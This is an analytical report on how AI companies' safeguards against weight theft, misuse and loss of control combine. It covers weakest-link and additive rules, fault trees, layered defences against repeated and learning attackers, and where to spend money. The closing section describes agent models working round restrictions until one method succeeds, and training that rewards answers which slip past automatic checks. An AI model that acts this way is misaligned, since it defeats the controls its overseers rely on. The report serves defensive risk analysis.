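# Weakest-link and additive structure in AI companies' defences against catastrophe

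## What does it mean for a defence to be only as strong as its weakest part?

An aggregation technology is a rule that turns several efforts into one overall level of protection. The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that are open to everybody and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Security researchers later applied it to computer systems. AI companies guard against catastrophe in several ways at once, and how those efforts combine determines how much the strong ones can make up for the weak ones.

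The usual picture is a wall defending a city. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives three versions of it. Suppose the wall's strength depends on all the labour that went into it. Then one builder's extra day makes up for another's day off. Suppose instead that the wall varies in height and the attackers come over at the lowest point. Now an extra course of stone anywhere else does nothing. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the separate efforts and F for their combined level, the rules are:

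- Additive, or total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the lowest of the efforts
- Best-shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the highest of the efforts

Varian treats the probability that the system works as a function of the combined level, F. This probability rises with F, but by less and less, so an F of 7 on a ten-point scale does not mean a 70% chance that the system works. He also remarks that many real systems mix the three cases.

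The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link and best-shot rules in *Public Choice* in 1983. Until then, economists had mostly assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) notes that Hirshleifer called a rule for combining contributions a "social composition function". *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (Brooks) retells his example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, including those who built higher dykes.

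The same defences can be only as strong as their weakest part in one kind of conflict but not in another. In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science*, Anderson and Moore imagine a medieval city where each family maintains one stretch of the wall. In a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle the dispute by single combat, it depends on the most valiant knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on the combined efforts of all the citizens. To tell which rule applies, one would need to know what kind of war to expect as well as what defences the city has.

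### The rules in between

Compensation is the extent to which strength in one dimension offsets weakness in another. The additive rule allows it in full and the weakest-link rule allows none, and a good many real cases must lie somewhere between. One formula covers the whole range:

X = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the overall level, the x's are the separate scores, and the w's are weights that sum to 1 and set how much each dimension counts. Decancq and Lugo (2010) use this formula in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* to combine dimensions such as a person's income, health and education into a single index. Cornes and Hartley use a closely related formula for public goods.

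The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average. With equal weights, a point gained on one dimension offsets a point lost on any other, however low that other score is. This is the additive rule, rescaled so that the result stays on the same scale as the scores.

As ρ nears 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which with equal weights is the nth root of the product of the n scores. A one percent gain on one dimension then offsets a one percent loss on another. A very low score therefore lowers the result much more, because even a small drop in it is a large percentage loss, which takes a large percentage gain elsewhere to offset. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, high scores compensate less and less for low ones, until X is simply the lowest score. As ρ rises above 1, the high scores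 count for more and more, and in the limit X is the highest score. Hirshleifer's two rules are these extremes, and Cornes and Hartley call the intermediate cases "weaker link" and "better shot".

When ρ is zero or negative, a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, whatever the other scores are. The result stays above zero if ρ is positive and at least one other score is above zero.

Decancq and Lugo also derive the rate of exchange between two dimensions. When scores are already on a common scale, a small gain on dimension 1 is worth (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁)^(1−ρ) times as much as the same gain on dimension 2. If the two dimensions have equal weight, and the weak one scores 1 and the strong one 9, a small gain on the weak one is worth the same as an equal gain on the strong one at ρ = 1, nine times as much at ρ = 0, and 81 times as much at ρ = −1. A manager who believed ρ was −1 would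 spend almost nothing on the strong dimension until the weak one had caught up.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the 1983 article, fills the gap another way. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and attaches a weight to each rank. If every weight is 1, the result is the plain sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the result is the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall as the contributions rise give everything in between. This version is attractive because the extra weight follows whichever effort is lowest, so nobody has to decide beforehand which dimension is critical.

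### Four scores, two companies

Suppose two imaginary companies each receive marks out of ten on four equally weighted dimensions. One gets 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the other gets 6 on all four.

| Rule | ρ | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (best-shot) | toward +∞ | 9 | 6 |
| Arithmetic mean (additive) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | toward 0 | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 3 | 6 |
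| Lowest score (weakest-link) | toward −∞ | 1 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean of the uneven company's scores is 28 divided by 4, which is 7. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of 9 × 9 × 9 × 1, or 729, which is about 5.2. Their harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocals sum to 4/3, so their average is 1/3 and the harmonic mean is 3. The even company gets 6 under every rule, since any average of four identical numbers is that number.

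The uneven company leads by a point on the arithmetic mean but trails on the geometric mean, and the two companies tie at a ρ of about 0.37. Moderate doubt that strengths compensate for weaknesses is therefore enough to prefer the even company, even for someone who rejects the stricter weakest-link rule. Decancq and Lugo found that most of the well-being indices they reviewed use a plain or weighted average, and any published safety scorecard that averages its marks makes the same choice of ρ = 1.

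Heavier weights can partly substitute for a lower ρ. If the dimension on which the uneven company scored 1 carried more than three-eighths of the total weight, that company would fall behind even on the arithmetic mean. But points on one dimension would still offset points on another at a fixed rate, so a company could make up for a score of 1 with enough points elsewhere, provided the scale had room for them. The weighting would also help only against a weakness in the dimension that somebody had singled out in advance. Hirshleifer's ranked weights avoid this second problem. With 0.7 on the lowest score and 0.1 on each of the rest, the uneven company gets 3.4, whichever dimension it scored 1 on.

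### What AI companies guard against, and how

This report is about companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the large AI models behind chatbots and software agents. A route to catastrophe is a way such a model could lead to serious harm, and three routes matter most for what follows.

Theft means that an outsider or a disloyal employee copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Misuse means that a customer uses the company's product to do harm, for example to plan an attack with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that the model acts against the intentions of the people running it, and they cannot stop or correct it.

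Other writers divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, uses three categories. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists them: malicious use, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or operate in unintended ways; and systemic risks, the broader harms to society from widespread use. Misuse falls under malicious use, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* places loss of control among the malfunctions.

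That scheme has no separate category for theft, and a thief would presumably go on to misuse the model. Theft deserves separate treatment because a thief runs the model on his own machines, beyond the company's filters and monitors. According to the IISD summary, misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A thief is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded one of these models.

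A company has four broad kinds of protective effort, called its safety dimensions, against these routes. Weight security keeps the weights from being copied, through measures such as access controls, hardened computers and staff vetting. Testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, ideally before anyone outside the company can use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, opens its chapter on risk assessment with system evaluations and gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own section.

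Oversight happens while a model is running. The company filters requests and answers, monitors the model's actions, and keeps people in a position to step in. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, human oversight gets harder as AI systems become more autonomous. Governance covers the company's decisions about itself, such as who may approve a release, which test results would halt one, and whether anyone can overrule an executive who is rushing. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the 2026 international report as finding that "most risk management initiatives remain voluntary", though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

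### One company in place of many builders

Hirshleifer's islanders and Varian's builders are separate people, each with his own costs and reasons to shirk. Most writing on AI safety as a public good also assumes separate contributors. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, treat safety as something that many companies and states supply together, and warn that each may underinvest in the hope of benefiting from the others' precautions. Applying the same formulas to the different efforts of a single company is another use of the theory and needs some care.

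There are precedents for applying the weakest-link rule within a single organisation. Anderson and Moore extend their example of a medieval city to a software firm. Programming there follows the weakest-link rule, because one careless programmer can introduce the flaw that lets an attacker in, while testing is additive, because finding flaws depends on the sum of everybody's testing. They advise hiring more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win on only one, so the weakest-link rule applies with a single decision-maker choosing all the efforts.

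The largest change is that conflict over who contributes, the subject of most of Varian's paper, matters less. A company that funds all four dimensions and sets their budgets resembles Varian's benchmark planner, who chooses every effort to maximise total benefit less total cost. That planner puts all the effort where it costs least under the additive rule, but buys the same level everywhere under the weakest-link rule, because effort above the lowest level adds cost without adding benefit.

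The resemblance is imperfect. Departments compete for money and staff, so some of the old shirking can return inside the firm. Even a company with perfect internal coordination has too little reason to spend on safety overall because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, it bears the cost of its safety measures while much of the benefit goes to other people. So it may balance its four dimensions well but at too low a level.

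Measurement also gets harder. One can compare the heights of two stretches of wall with a rod, but weight security and governance have no common unit. Decancq and Lugo stress that scores in different units must be converted to a common basis before they can sensibly be combined, and the result under the weakest-link rule depends heavily on that conversion. To say that security is the lowest of four scores, one must already have decided that a 4 for security and a 4 for governance mean equal protection. If the assessor marks governance leniently, it may be the weakest part without receiving the lowest score. The geometric mean is less sensitive to this problem, because multiplying every company's governance score by the same factor changes all the results in proportion and leaves the ranking the same.

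The same value of ρ also need not suit every pair of dimensions. Decancq and Lugo make this point about health, schooling and income, and suggest combining them in stages, with a different exponent at each stage. At an AI company, good oversight might make up for some missed testing more readily than for stolen weights, but this is a conjecture about how the safeguards work, which we cannot test with the formula.

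Brooks's objection to Anarchia is that an islander can build a dyke round the whole of his own land, along the inland boundary as well as the shore. On a square island divided equally between two owners, he needs three lengths of dyke to do this instead of two for the shore alone, but he no longer floods if his neighbour builds nothing. The weakest-link rule therefore holds on the island only while nobody builds inland. Similarly, poor work on one safety dimension undoes the work on the others only where the harm it lets in meets no further barrier. If a company had kept the most dangerous biology out of a model's training, for instance, a thief who got past weak security would steal a less dangerous model.

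## When do safeguards add up, and when does one gap undo the rest?

Two safeguards can make up for each other only if harm has to get past both of them. For example, better filters on a company's product do nothing to stop a thief. Engineers draw such arrangements as fault trees, a method that dates from a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) sets out the arithmetic. The failure being analysed goes at the top of the tree, and the events that could cause it go below, joined by gates. A failure passes through an AND gate only if every event beneath the gate occurs, and through an OR gate if at least one does.

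In its simplest form, an AI company's tree has an OR gate at the top, because theft, misuse or loss of control would each be enough for a catastrophe. Each of these routes has an AND gate joining its layers, or individual safeguards, because harm comes by that route only if all of them fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends modelling AI risk in much this way, by laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely each step is.

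### Along one route

Let qᵢ be the probability that layer i fails to stop an attempt. If the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the probability that harm gets through all n of them is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together drops quickly as more are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together only one time in ten billion, which is a hundred million times less often than the single technique fails.

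Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Call a layer's strength xᵢ = −log₁₀ qᵢ, which counts the tenfold cuts in risk that the layer provides. A layer that fails one time in ten has a strength of 1, one that fails one time in a hundred has a strength of 2, and one that fails one time in five has a strength of about 0.7. The strength of the whole route is then

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

This is the additive rule with effort measured on a logarithmic scale, and any layer on the route can fully compensate for another. If one layer's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the company can offset the increase by halving the failure probability of any other layer on the route. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg reach the same result for threats to humanity as a whole in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. In their model, a threat has to get past prevention, response and then resilience,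 with probabilities c, g and e. The chance of extinction is c × g × e, so halving any of the three halves it.

Jahanian also points out that a route is never riskier than its best layer, because no probability exceeds 1 and so adding a layer cannot raise the product. A useless layer, with q = 1, leaves the others as effective as they were. A single route is therefore unlike a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

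The arithmetic is simple, but it appears less often than one would expect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the same product rule for generative systems and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". One reason for caution is that multiplying failure rates measured one layer at a time assumes that the layers fail independently. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques always failed together, the risk would still be one in ten. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining g as the chance that a threat passes the second barrier given that it has passed the first, and e likewise, so the product is correct however the layers are related.

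### Across routes

A company avoids catastrophe only if every route holds. With m routes that fail independently, and risks Q₁ to Qₘ, the total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂) … (1 − Qₘ)

Jahanian notes that this formula gives an upper bound on the risk when routes share layers. Adding the route risks together is easier but gives a looser upper bound. The total risk is at least that of the riskiest route, because that route alone is enough to cause a catastrophe.

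The combined risk from three routes is at least the largest of the three risks and at most three times that. A factor of three is a little under half a unit on the scale of tenfold cuts, so the result is close to the weakest-link rule: a company's overall protection is at most half a unit below that of its weakest route. Improving the other two routes cannot raise it above that route's level.

Small risks very nearly add across routes, so cutting 0.005 from the risk of theft lowers the total by about as much as cutting 0.005 from the risk of misuse. This resembles the additive rule, but one route can still dominate because routes differ in how much risk is left to remove. A route whose risk is already 0.008 can be cut by at most 0.008, while a route at 0.10 has more than twelve times as much to remove. If three routes each carried a risk of 0.04, the total would be about 0.115, and halving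 any one of them would bring it to about 0.097. That company would have no weakest link, and its main problem would be the number of routes.

A safety dimension can therefore be a weakest link only for a particular route to catastrophe. Weight security may be the only defence against theft of the weights but do nothing to stop a paying customer from misusing the product. Testing might be one of several defences against misuse but the only one against a danger that nobody has thought to monitor.

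### Three routes with made-up numbers

Nobody has good figures for these probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on catastrophic AI risk usually handles uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities. Touzet and colleagues add that most published estimates measure a model's capabilities, which are an input to the risk and not the risk itself. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real company. They are for a case in which each route faces one serious attempt or incident and all layers fail independently.

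| Route | Failure probability of each layer | Route risk | Strength (tenfold cuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Misuse | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | 2.1 |
| Loss of control | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.7 |

The total risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.992 × 0.98), or about 0.125. Theft accounts for most of it.

If the company adds a fourth misuse layer as good as the other three, the risk of misuse falls by four-fifths, to 0.0016, but the total risk falls only to about 0.119. Even perfect protection against misuse would leave the total at 0.118. If the company instead halves the risk of theft, to 0.05, the total falls to about 0.076.

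Theft is the least protected route because it has only one layer of defence, even though that layer is as good as any in the table. Each of the misuse layers is twice as likely to fail. An assessor who graded the safeguards one at a time would therefore miss the weakness, ranking weight security joint top and the misuse filters joint bottom, and would advise the company to improve the filters.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a failure's "risk reduction worth" as the fall in total risk if that failure could never happen. In the example, it is about 0.097 for theft, 0.018 for loss of control and 0.007 for misuse. Such uneven contributions are common in engineering. The handbook reports that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the total probability. The gaps are often so wide that the ranking stays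 the same even with considerable error in the data, which is encouraging for AI safety, where the data are poor.

"Risk achievement worth" is the rise in total risk if a given failure were certain. If one misuse layer failed completely, the risk of misuse would rise from 0.008 to 0.04 and the total from 0.125 to about 0.153. That increase of 0.028 is four times the reduction the company could gain by making the same layer perfect. A company may therefore have to maintain a safeguard even when improving it would be a poor way to spend new money.

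Some safeguards help block more than one route. Suppose the company leaves dangerous biology out of the model's training, and thieves and malicious customers both want the model for exactly that knowledge. Suppose also that the measure fails half the time, because the model picks up enough of the subject anyway. The new layer halves the risk on both routes, and the total falls to about 0.073. The fourth misuse layer reduced the total far less, even though it failed only one time in five. In Jahanian's general formula, the failure probability of a layer common to every route multiplies the whole expression, so a layer that fails half the time would halve the total risk.

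### Many attempts

So far each route has faced a single attempt, and real attackers can try again. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what repetition does to a layered defence. A computer worm uses the same technique over and over, so against a given target its attempts tend to all fail or all succeed. AI agents might vary their attacks enough to make each one a fresh, independent try. If there are n layers and each fails with probability p, one attempt gets through with probability pⁿ, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

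L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L and pⁿ are both small, this rearranges to N ≈ L/pⁿ, which is the number of attacks the defence can take before the chance of a breach reaches L. Each extra layer multiplies that number by 1/p, so attackers need exponentially more attempts as the defender adds layers. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at one in a thousand against five attacks. By the same formula, 25 such layers would keep it there against a million attacks, and 41 against a trillion.

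The number of attempts can also change which route is riskiest. If a hundred customers each make one independent attempt at misuse with a 0.008 chance of success, the risk from misuse rises from 0.008 to about 0.55, well above the risk from theft. It seems likely that far more people can attempt misuse than can attempt to steal weights, so a company that ranked its routes by the chance of success per attempt could easily rank them wrongly. Three more layers of the same quality would bring the risk from a hundred attempts back under 0.01.

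Lohn gives every layer the same failure probability, p, and calls this the conservative assumption. For a given average failure probability, the product is largest when all the probabilities are equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks. A layer that never fails and one that always fails have the same average, but together they let nothing through. Unequal probabilities also lower the risk in less extreme cases. Three misuse layers at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.35 have the same average as three at 0.2, but the risk on the route is 0.0035 instead of 0.008.

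Varian's planner does the opposite under the weakest-link rule and buys the same level everywhere. But a company shouldn't necessarily make its layers uneven on purpose, because the comparison holds the average failure probability fixed, not the budget. Lowering one layer's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.05 could cost far more than the company saves by letting another's rise from 0.2 to 0.35.

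Adding layers helps little unless they have some real chance of stopping the attacker. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a capable enough attacker may pass any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. Consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would not keep out a state's hackers, however many were stacked together, and one highly secure layer would be worth more. Chris Leong, a commenter on the post, compared relying on weak layers to stopping a tank with a line of six children. Lohn's formula can account for this, since p depends on who is attacking. Ten layers let through about one attack in 4,600 at p = 0.43, but nine in ten at p = 0.99.

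Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers do not see many weak barriers and one strong barrier as alternatives. They assume that any barrier may fail, however good it looks, so they want more than one. OscarD answered that resources are limited and somebody has to choose between them. Both seem right, and the choice depends on the resources each option needs.

### Attackers who learn

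Independent attempts are a generous assumption in one respect, because the attacker forgets everything between them. Lohn also considers attackers who remember. At the extreme, each layer stops the first probe, and the attacker then knows for certain how to beat it. He needs just two attempts per layer, or 2n in all. More generally, suppose that each try at a layer succeeds with probability p and that the layer stays broken for him afterwards. On average he fails about (1 − p)/p times at each layer, so the whole defence costs him

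N = n(1 − p)/p

attempts. The number of layers was an exponent in the earlier formula, and here it only multiplies. Take layers that each fail one time in fifty. Against an attacker who forgets, two of them hold for 2,500 attempts on average and three hold for 125,000. Against an attacker who learns, two cost him 98 attempts and three cost him 147. (Unequal layers still do better: Lohn finds that two layers at 0.01 and 0.03 cost 131 attempts, against 98 for two at the average of 0.02.)

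Every layer will fall to such an attacker eventually. What the layers provide is a long series of attempts, and each attempt gives the company a chance to notice him. If he escapes detection on any one attempt with probability u, he gets through the whole defence unseen with probability u raised to the power n(1 − p)/p. For N_A separate attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^(N_A)

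In Lohn's worked example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defence. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 layers is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate lowers that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

For hard layers and low detection rates, Lohn reduces this to a rule of thumb. With d = 1 − u as the detection rate, the defence is viable only if

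nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

and in practice the left side should exceed 1 by more than a little. The three defensive quantities appear as a product. A company can therefore trade a doubling of one against a halving of another, but if d is zero the product is zero, however many layers there are. Fifteen excellent layers that nobody watches are only a matter of patience to an attacker who learns. Monitoring thus becomes something that other strengths cannot replace, which it was not when attackers forgot.

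Lohn assumes that a company which catches an intruder can tell from its logs what he broke, and repairs all of it. He also assumes that attackers do not share what they have learned, since defenders might be listening. The second assumption seems doubtful for people who publish tricks for getting past a chatbot's filters, and the true risk from them would be higher than the model estimates. The model also overstates risk in one respect, because it leaves out that a repair prompted by one attacker may shut out others who had found the same hole.

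Speed matters for a similar reason. In another of Lohn's models, each layer only has to delay the intruder. If each layer takes him a time τ to pass, and the defenders detect intruders at a rate λ, he passes n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). With λτ at 1, about twenty layers are enough against a million attacks. If attack and defence speed up by the same factor, λτ stays the same, although more attacks can take place in the same period. If only the attackers get faster and λτ halves, the company needs twice as many layers to keep each attack's chance of success the same. Defenders can also slow the attack, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or throttling data transfers. Throttling seems well suited to protecting a model's weights, because the files are so large.

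### Where the next dollar should go

How the company should divide its money depends on how far each safeguard reduces total risk per dollar. The three-route example leaves out costs, so it doesn't show that all the money should go into stopping theft, or into whatever else is weakest.

How much the next dollar spent on a layer reduces total risk depends on two quantities. One is how much total risk falls when the layer's failure probability falls slightly, which NASA's handbook calls Birnbaum's importance measure. The other is how far a dollar lowers that failure probability. The product of the two is the risk reduction per dollar. If it is higher at one layer than at another, the company can cut its risk at no extra cost by moving a dollar to the layer where it is higher. Moving money no longer helps when the reduction per dollar is equal at every layer that gets money and lower at every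 layer that gets none. According to NASA, this kind of calculation has cut the resources needed in various industries by as much as 40% with no increase in risk.

Within one route, halving any layer's failure probability has the same effect on the route's risk, so the best choice is the layer that is cheapest to halve, whether or not it is the weakest. Between routes, a halving is worth more where the risk is higher. In the example, halving the risk of theft lowers the total by about 0.049, while halving the risk of misuse lowers it by about 0.0035. Reducing theft is therefore the better investment unless halving its risk costs more than about fourteen times as much.

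It might make sense to strengthen the safest route first if doing so costs little. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that halving the risk of theft costs $100 million and each new misuse layer costs $5 million. The first new misuse layer would cut the total by 0.0056, or about 0.0011 per million dollars, while the theft project would cut it by only about 0.0005 per million. The misuse layer should come first, although misuse was already the safest of the three routes. A second new misuse layer would cut the total by only about 0.0002 per million, so the money should then go to preventing theft.

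That reversal comes from diminishing returns. As the easy improvements to one layer run out, the next layer becomes equally good value, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all the layers that have a decent chance of stopping a threat. A small budget may run out before that point, so concentrating it can be better. Similarly, OscarD argues that a single researcher may achieve more by working on one layer than by dividing their time among several.

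Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe a case where the weakest layer of defence isn't worth strengthening. Astronomers can scan for large asteroids, and engineers may be able to deflect one. If one struck anyway, stored food could help some people survive. A third layer, between prevention and survival, is the response meant to keep a catastrophe from becoming global. It would almost certainly fail against a large asteroid, and there may be little anyone can do to improve its chances. The right policy is to spend on the other two layers instead.

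Companies face smaller versions of the same problem. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, show that a firm should spend more on protecting information only while each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of expected loss, and that the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting at all. They give the example of a firm's plan to sell a business unit, which so many people already know about that no affordable amount of monitoring would keep it secret. In one of their cases, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing on protecting information that an attack would expose less than about 10% or more than about 70% of the time.

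The result depends on how the cost of protection rises. Gordon and Loeb also give a family of cost curves for which the best investment never falls as vulnerability rises. Their model assumes a firm that cares only about the average outcome, so they exclude catastrophic losses from it. Their best-known finding is that, for two broad families of curves, a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. That limit is therefore no guide to spending on catastrophic AI risk, and it may be too low even for ordinary firms. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also makes choices. The defender's best investment is then generally well above the level given by Gordon and Loeb's model.

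In the asteroid example, prevention and resilience lie on the same route, so if one layer is hopeless, money can go to the other. In the three-route example, theft has only one layer. If the company could not afford to improve that layer, spending on misuse and loss of control would still reduce the total risk, but never below 0.10. To get lower, the company would have to add a second layer to the theft route, for example by leaving the dangerous biology out of training, or decide not to train a model it could not protect.

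## How do attackers and defenders behave when the weakest part decides the outcome?

So far each route to catastrophe has had a fixed risk, whatever happened on the others. An attacker who can compare routes will choose the easiest. Suppose a hostile group wants an AI model's help with building a weapon and has the means for one attempt. As in the earlier example, it could steal the weights, with a 0.10 chance of success, or misuse the company's product, with a chance of 0.008. If the group tossed a coin to decide, its chance of success would be 0.054. If it knows which route is easier, it goes for the weights and its chance is 0.10. For an attacker with one attempt who knows the risk on each of m routes, the total risk is

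R = max(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₘ)

The company's protection against him is then exactly that of its weakest route, where before it was only close to it.

Suppose the company now cuts the chance that theft succeeds to 0.001. The group that picks its route by coin toss now has a 0.0045 chance of success, but the group that compares routes switches to misuse and still has a 0.008 chance. Once theft is harder than misuse, further work on weight security doesn't reduce the second group's chance of success, although it would still help against a group that can only steal.

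*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how payment card fraud shifted after British banks replaced signatures with PINs. The banks expected fraud in shops to decline, and it did, but they did not expect fraudsters to change tactics so quickly. Criminals kept cloning British cards but used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud by phone and internet, where nobody had to present a card, rose much higher than the banks had forecast.

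The easiest route also depends on who is attacking. An intelligence service might bribe an engineer or break into a data centre, which an ordinary customer could hardly do. A company with several kinds of attacker therefore has an easiest route for each kind, and the risks from all of them still add up.

In laboratory contests, attackers tend to concentrate on one target. Kovenock's *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* reports experiments in which an attacker needs to win only one target and a defender must hold them all. When the larger force always won a target, attackers put everything into a single target more than 80% of the time, as theory predicts. When the larger force only had better odds, theory predicts an even spread, but attackers still chose a single target almost 45% of the time. They picked that target at random, which makes sense if a defender who could predict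 it would reinforce it. A company that has evened out its defences should therefore not infer too much from where the last attack came.

### Why most internet users escape harm

Attackers don't always seem to find the weakest link. Many internet users neglect basic precautions, yet a majority appear to come to no harm in any given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, attribute this to the scale of the attacks. Someone who attacks a million people at once has to make a profit over all of them, so he faces the sum of their efforts rather than just the effort of the least careful. A thief who knew the name of your dog might occasionally get into your bank account with it, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

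According to Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, an attack is profitable only when its average gain, counting failures, exceeds its cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Both of these steps are harder than they look. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every twenty attempts to break even, they must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else. A stolen bank password is hard to turn into money because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. The thief therefore needs accomplices to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers.

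There are also far too few attackers to target everyone. Herley points out that with two billion users, even two million criminals would each have a thousand users to target. Advice to block every possible attack implies that partial protection is worthless, which would leave almost everyone with nothing useful to do.

### A few valuable targets

Florêncio and Herley's objection applies poorly to the theft of a leading AI company's weights. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who spends effort on each target separately needs value to be easy to see and concentrated in a few targets. Leading AI companies fit this description well, because they are few and well known, and each has models that cost a great deal to train. A state would not have to search a large population for a target. It could run a stolen model on its own computers, without needing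 accomplices to turn it into cash, and it might want the model for military reasons even if the theft lost money.

Herley accepts that defending against every attack suits high-assurance settings, and objects only to applying that standard to the whole internet. His profit condition stops constraining the attacker if the prize is infinitely valuable or the attack costs nothing, but neither is quite true of a state stealing an AI model. The state has a limited number of top hackers, and using them on one target keeps them from working on others. The theft is also worth no more to the state than the cost of getting an equally good model some other way, including the cost of delay. If the state could train such a model itself just as quickly for five billion dollars, it would have no reason to spend six billion on stealing one. A company can therefore still deter a state by making theft more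 expensive, though it may have to make it much more expensive.

Varian ends his paper with a sketch of such a contest, between one attacker and one defender whose efforts offset each other. He concludes that the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, and that the defender has to make the maximum effort if the attacker's ratio is lower. Varian's algebra doesn't establish this, though it is plausible for a company facing a state. He assumes that each extra unit of defence helps the defender less than the one before, which implies that each extra unit of attack helps the attacker more than the one before. The attacker should therefore make either no effort or the maximum effort, but Varian's solution allows him to choose a level in between.

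The objection is stronger for misuse. A filter that adds ten minutes to each letter a swindler writes with a chatbot may make his fraud unprofitable, even if he can always get past it eventually. The same filter would do little against someone who wants to cause mass deaths and needs to succeed only once. Florêncio and Herley's additive picture therefore seems about right for ordinary crime, but the weakest link matters more for catastrophic misuse.

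Cheaper attacks would also weaken the protection ordinary users get from being too much trouble to attack. The blogger lucavauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model that Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, in which an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the code. If AI cuts that cost, attackers can profit from thousands of niche programs they used to ignore, presumably including some that run inside AI companies.

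### Accidents, and models that try another way

Accidents, unlike attacks, aren't aimed at gaps in a company's defences, so if the company halves the rate of one kind of accident, the other kinds stay as frequent as before and it keeps the whole benefit. The total risk is close to the sum of the small risks from the separate routes, as in the fault tree, and a mediocre safeguard on a rarely used system may never matter.

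An AI model can fail by accident, as when it misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files. It can also find a gap in a company's safeguards without intending any harm. When a company uses a model as an agent, the model tries different ways of completing its task, and if a restriction blocks one method, it may try others until one works. Training can also lead a model to exploit gaps. If an automatic check misses a certain kind of bad answer, and training rewards whatever passes the check, bad answers of that kind will become more common.

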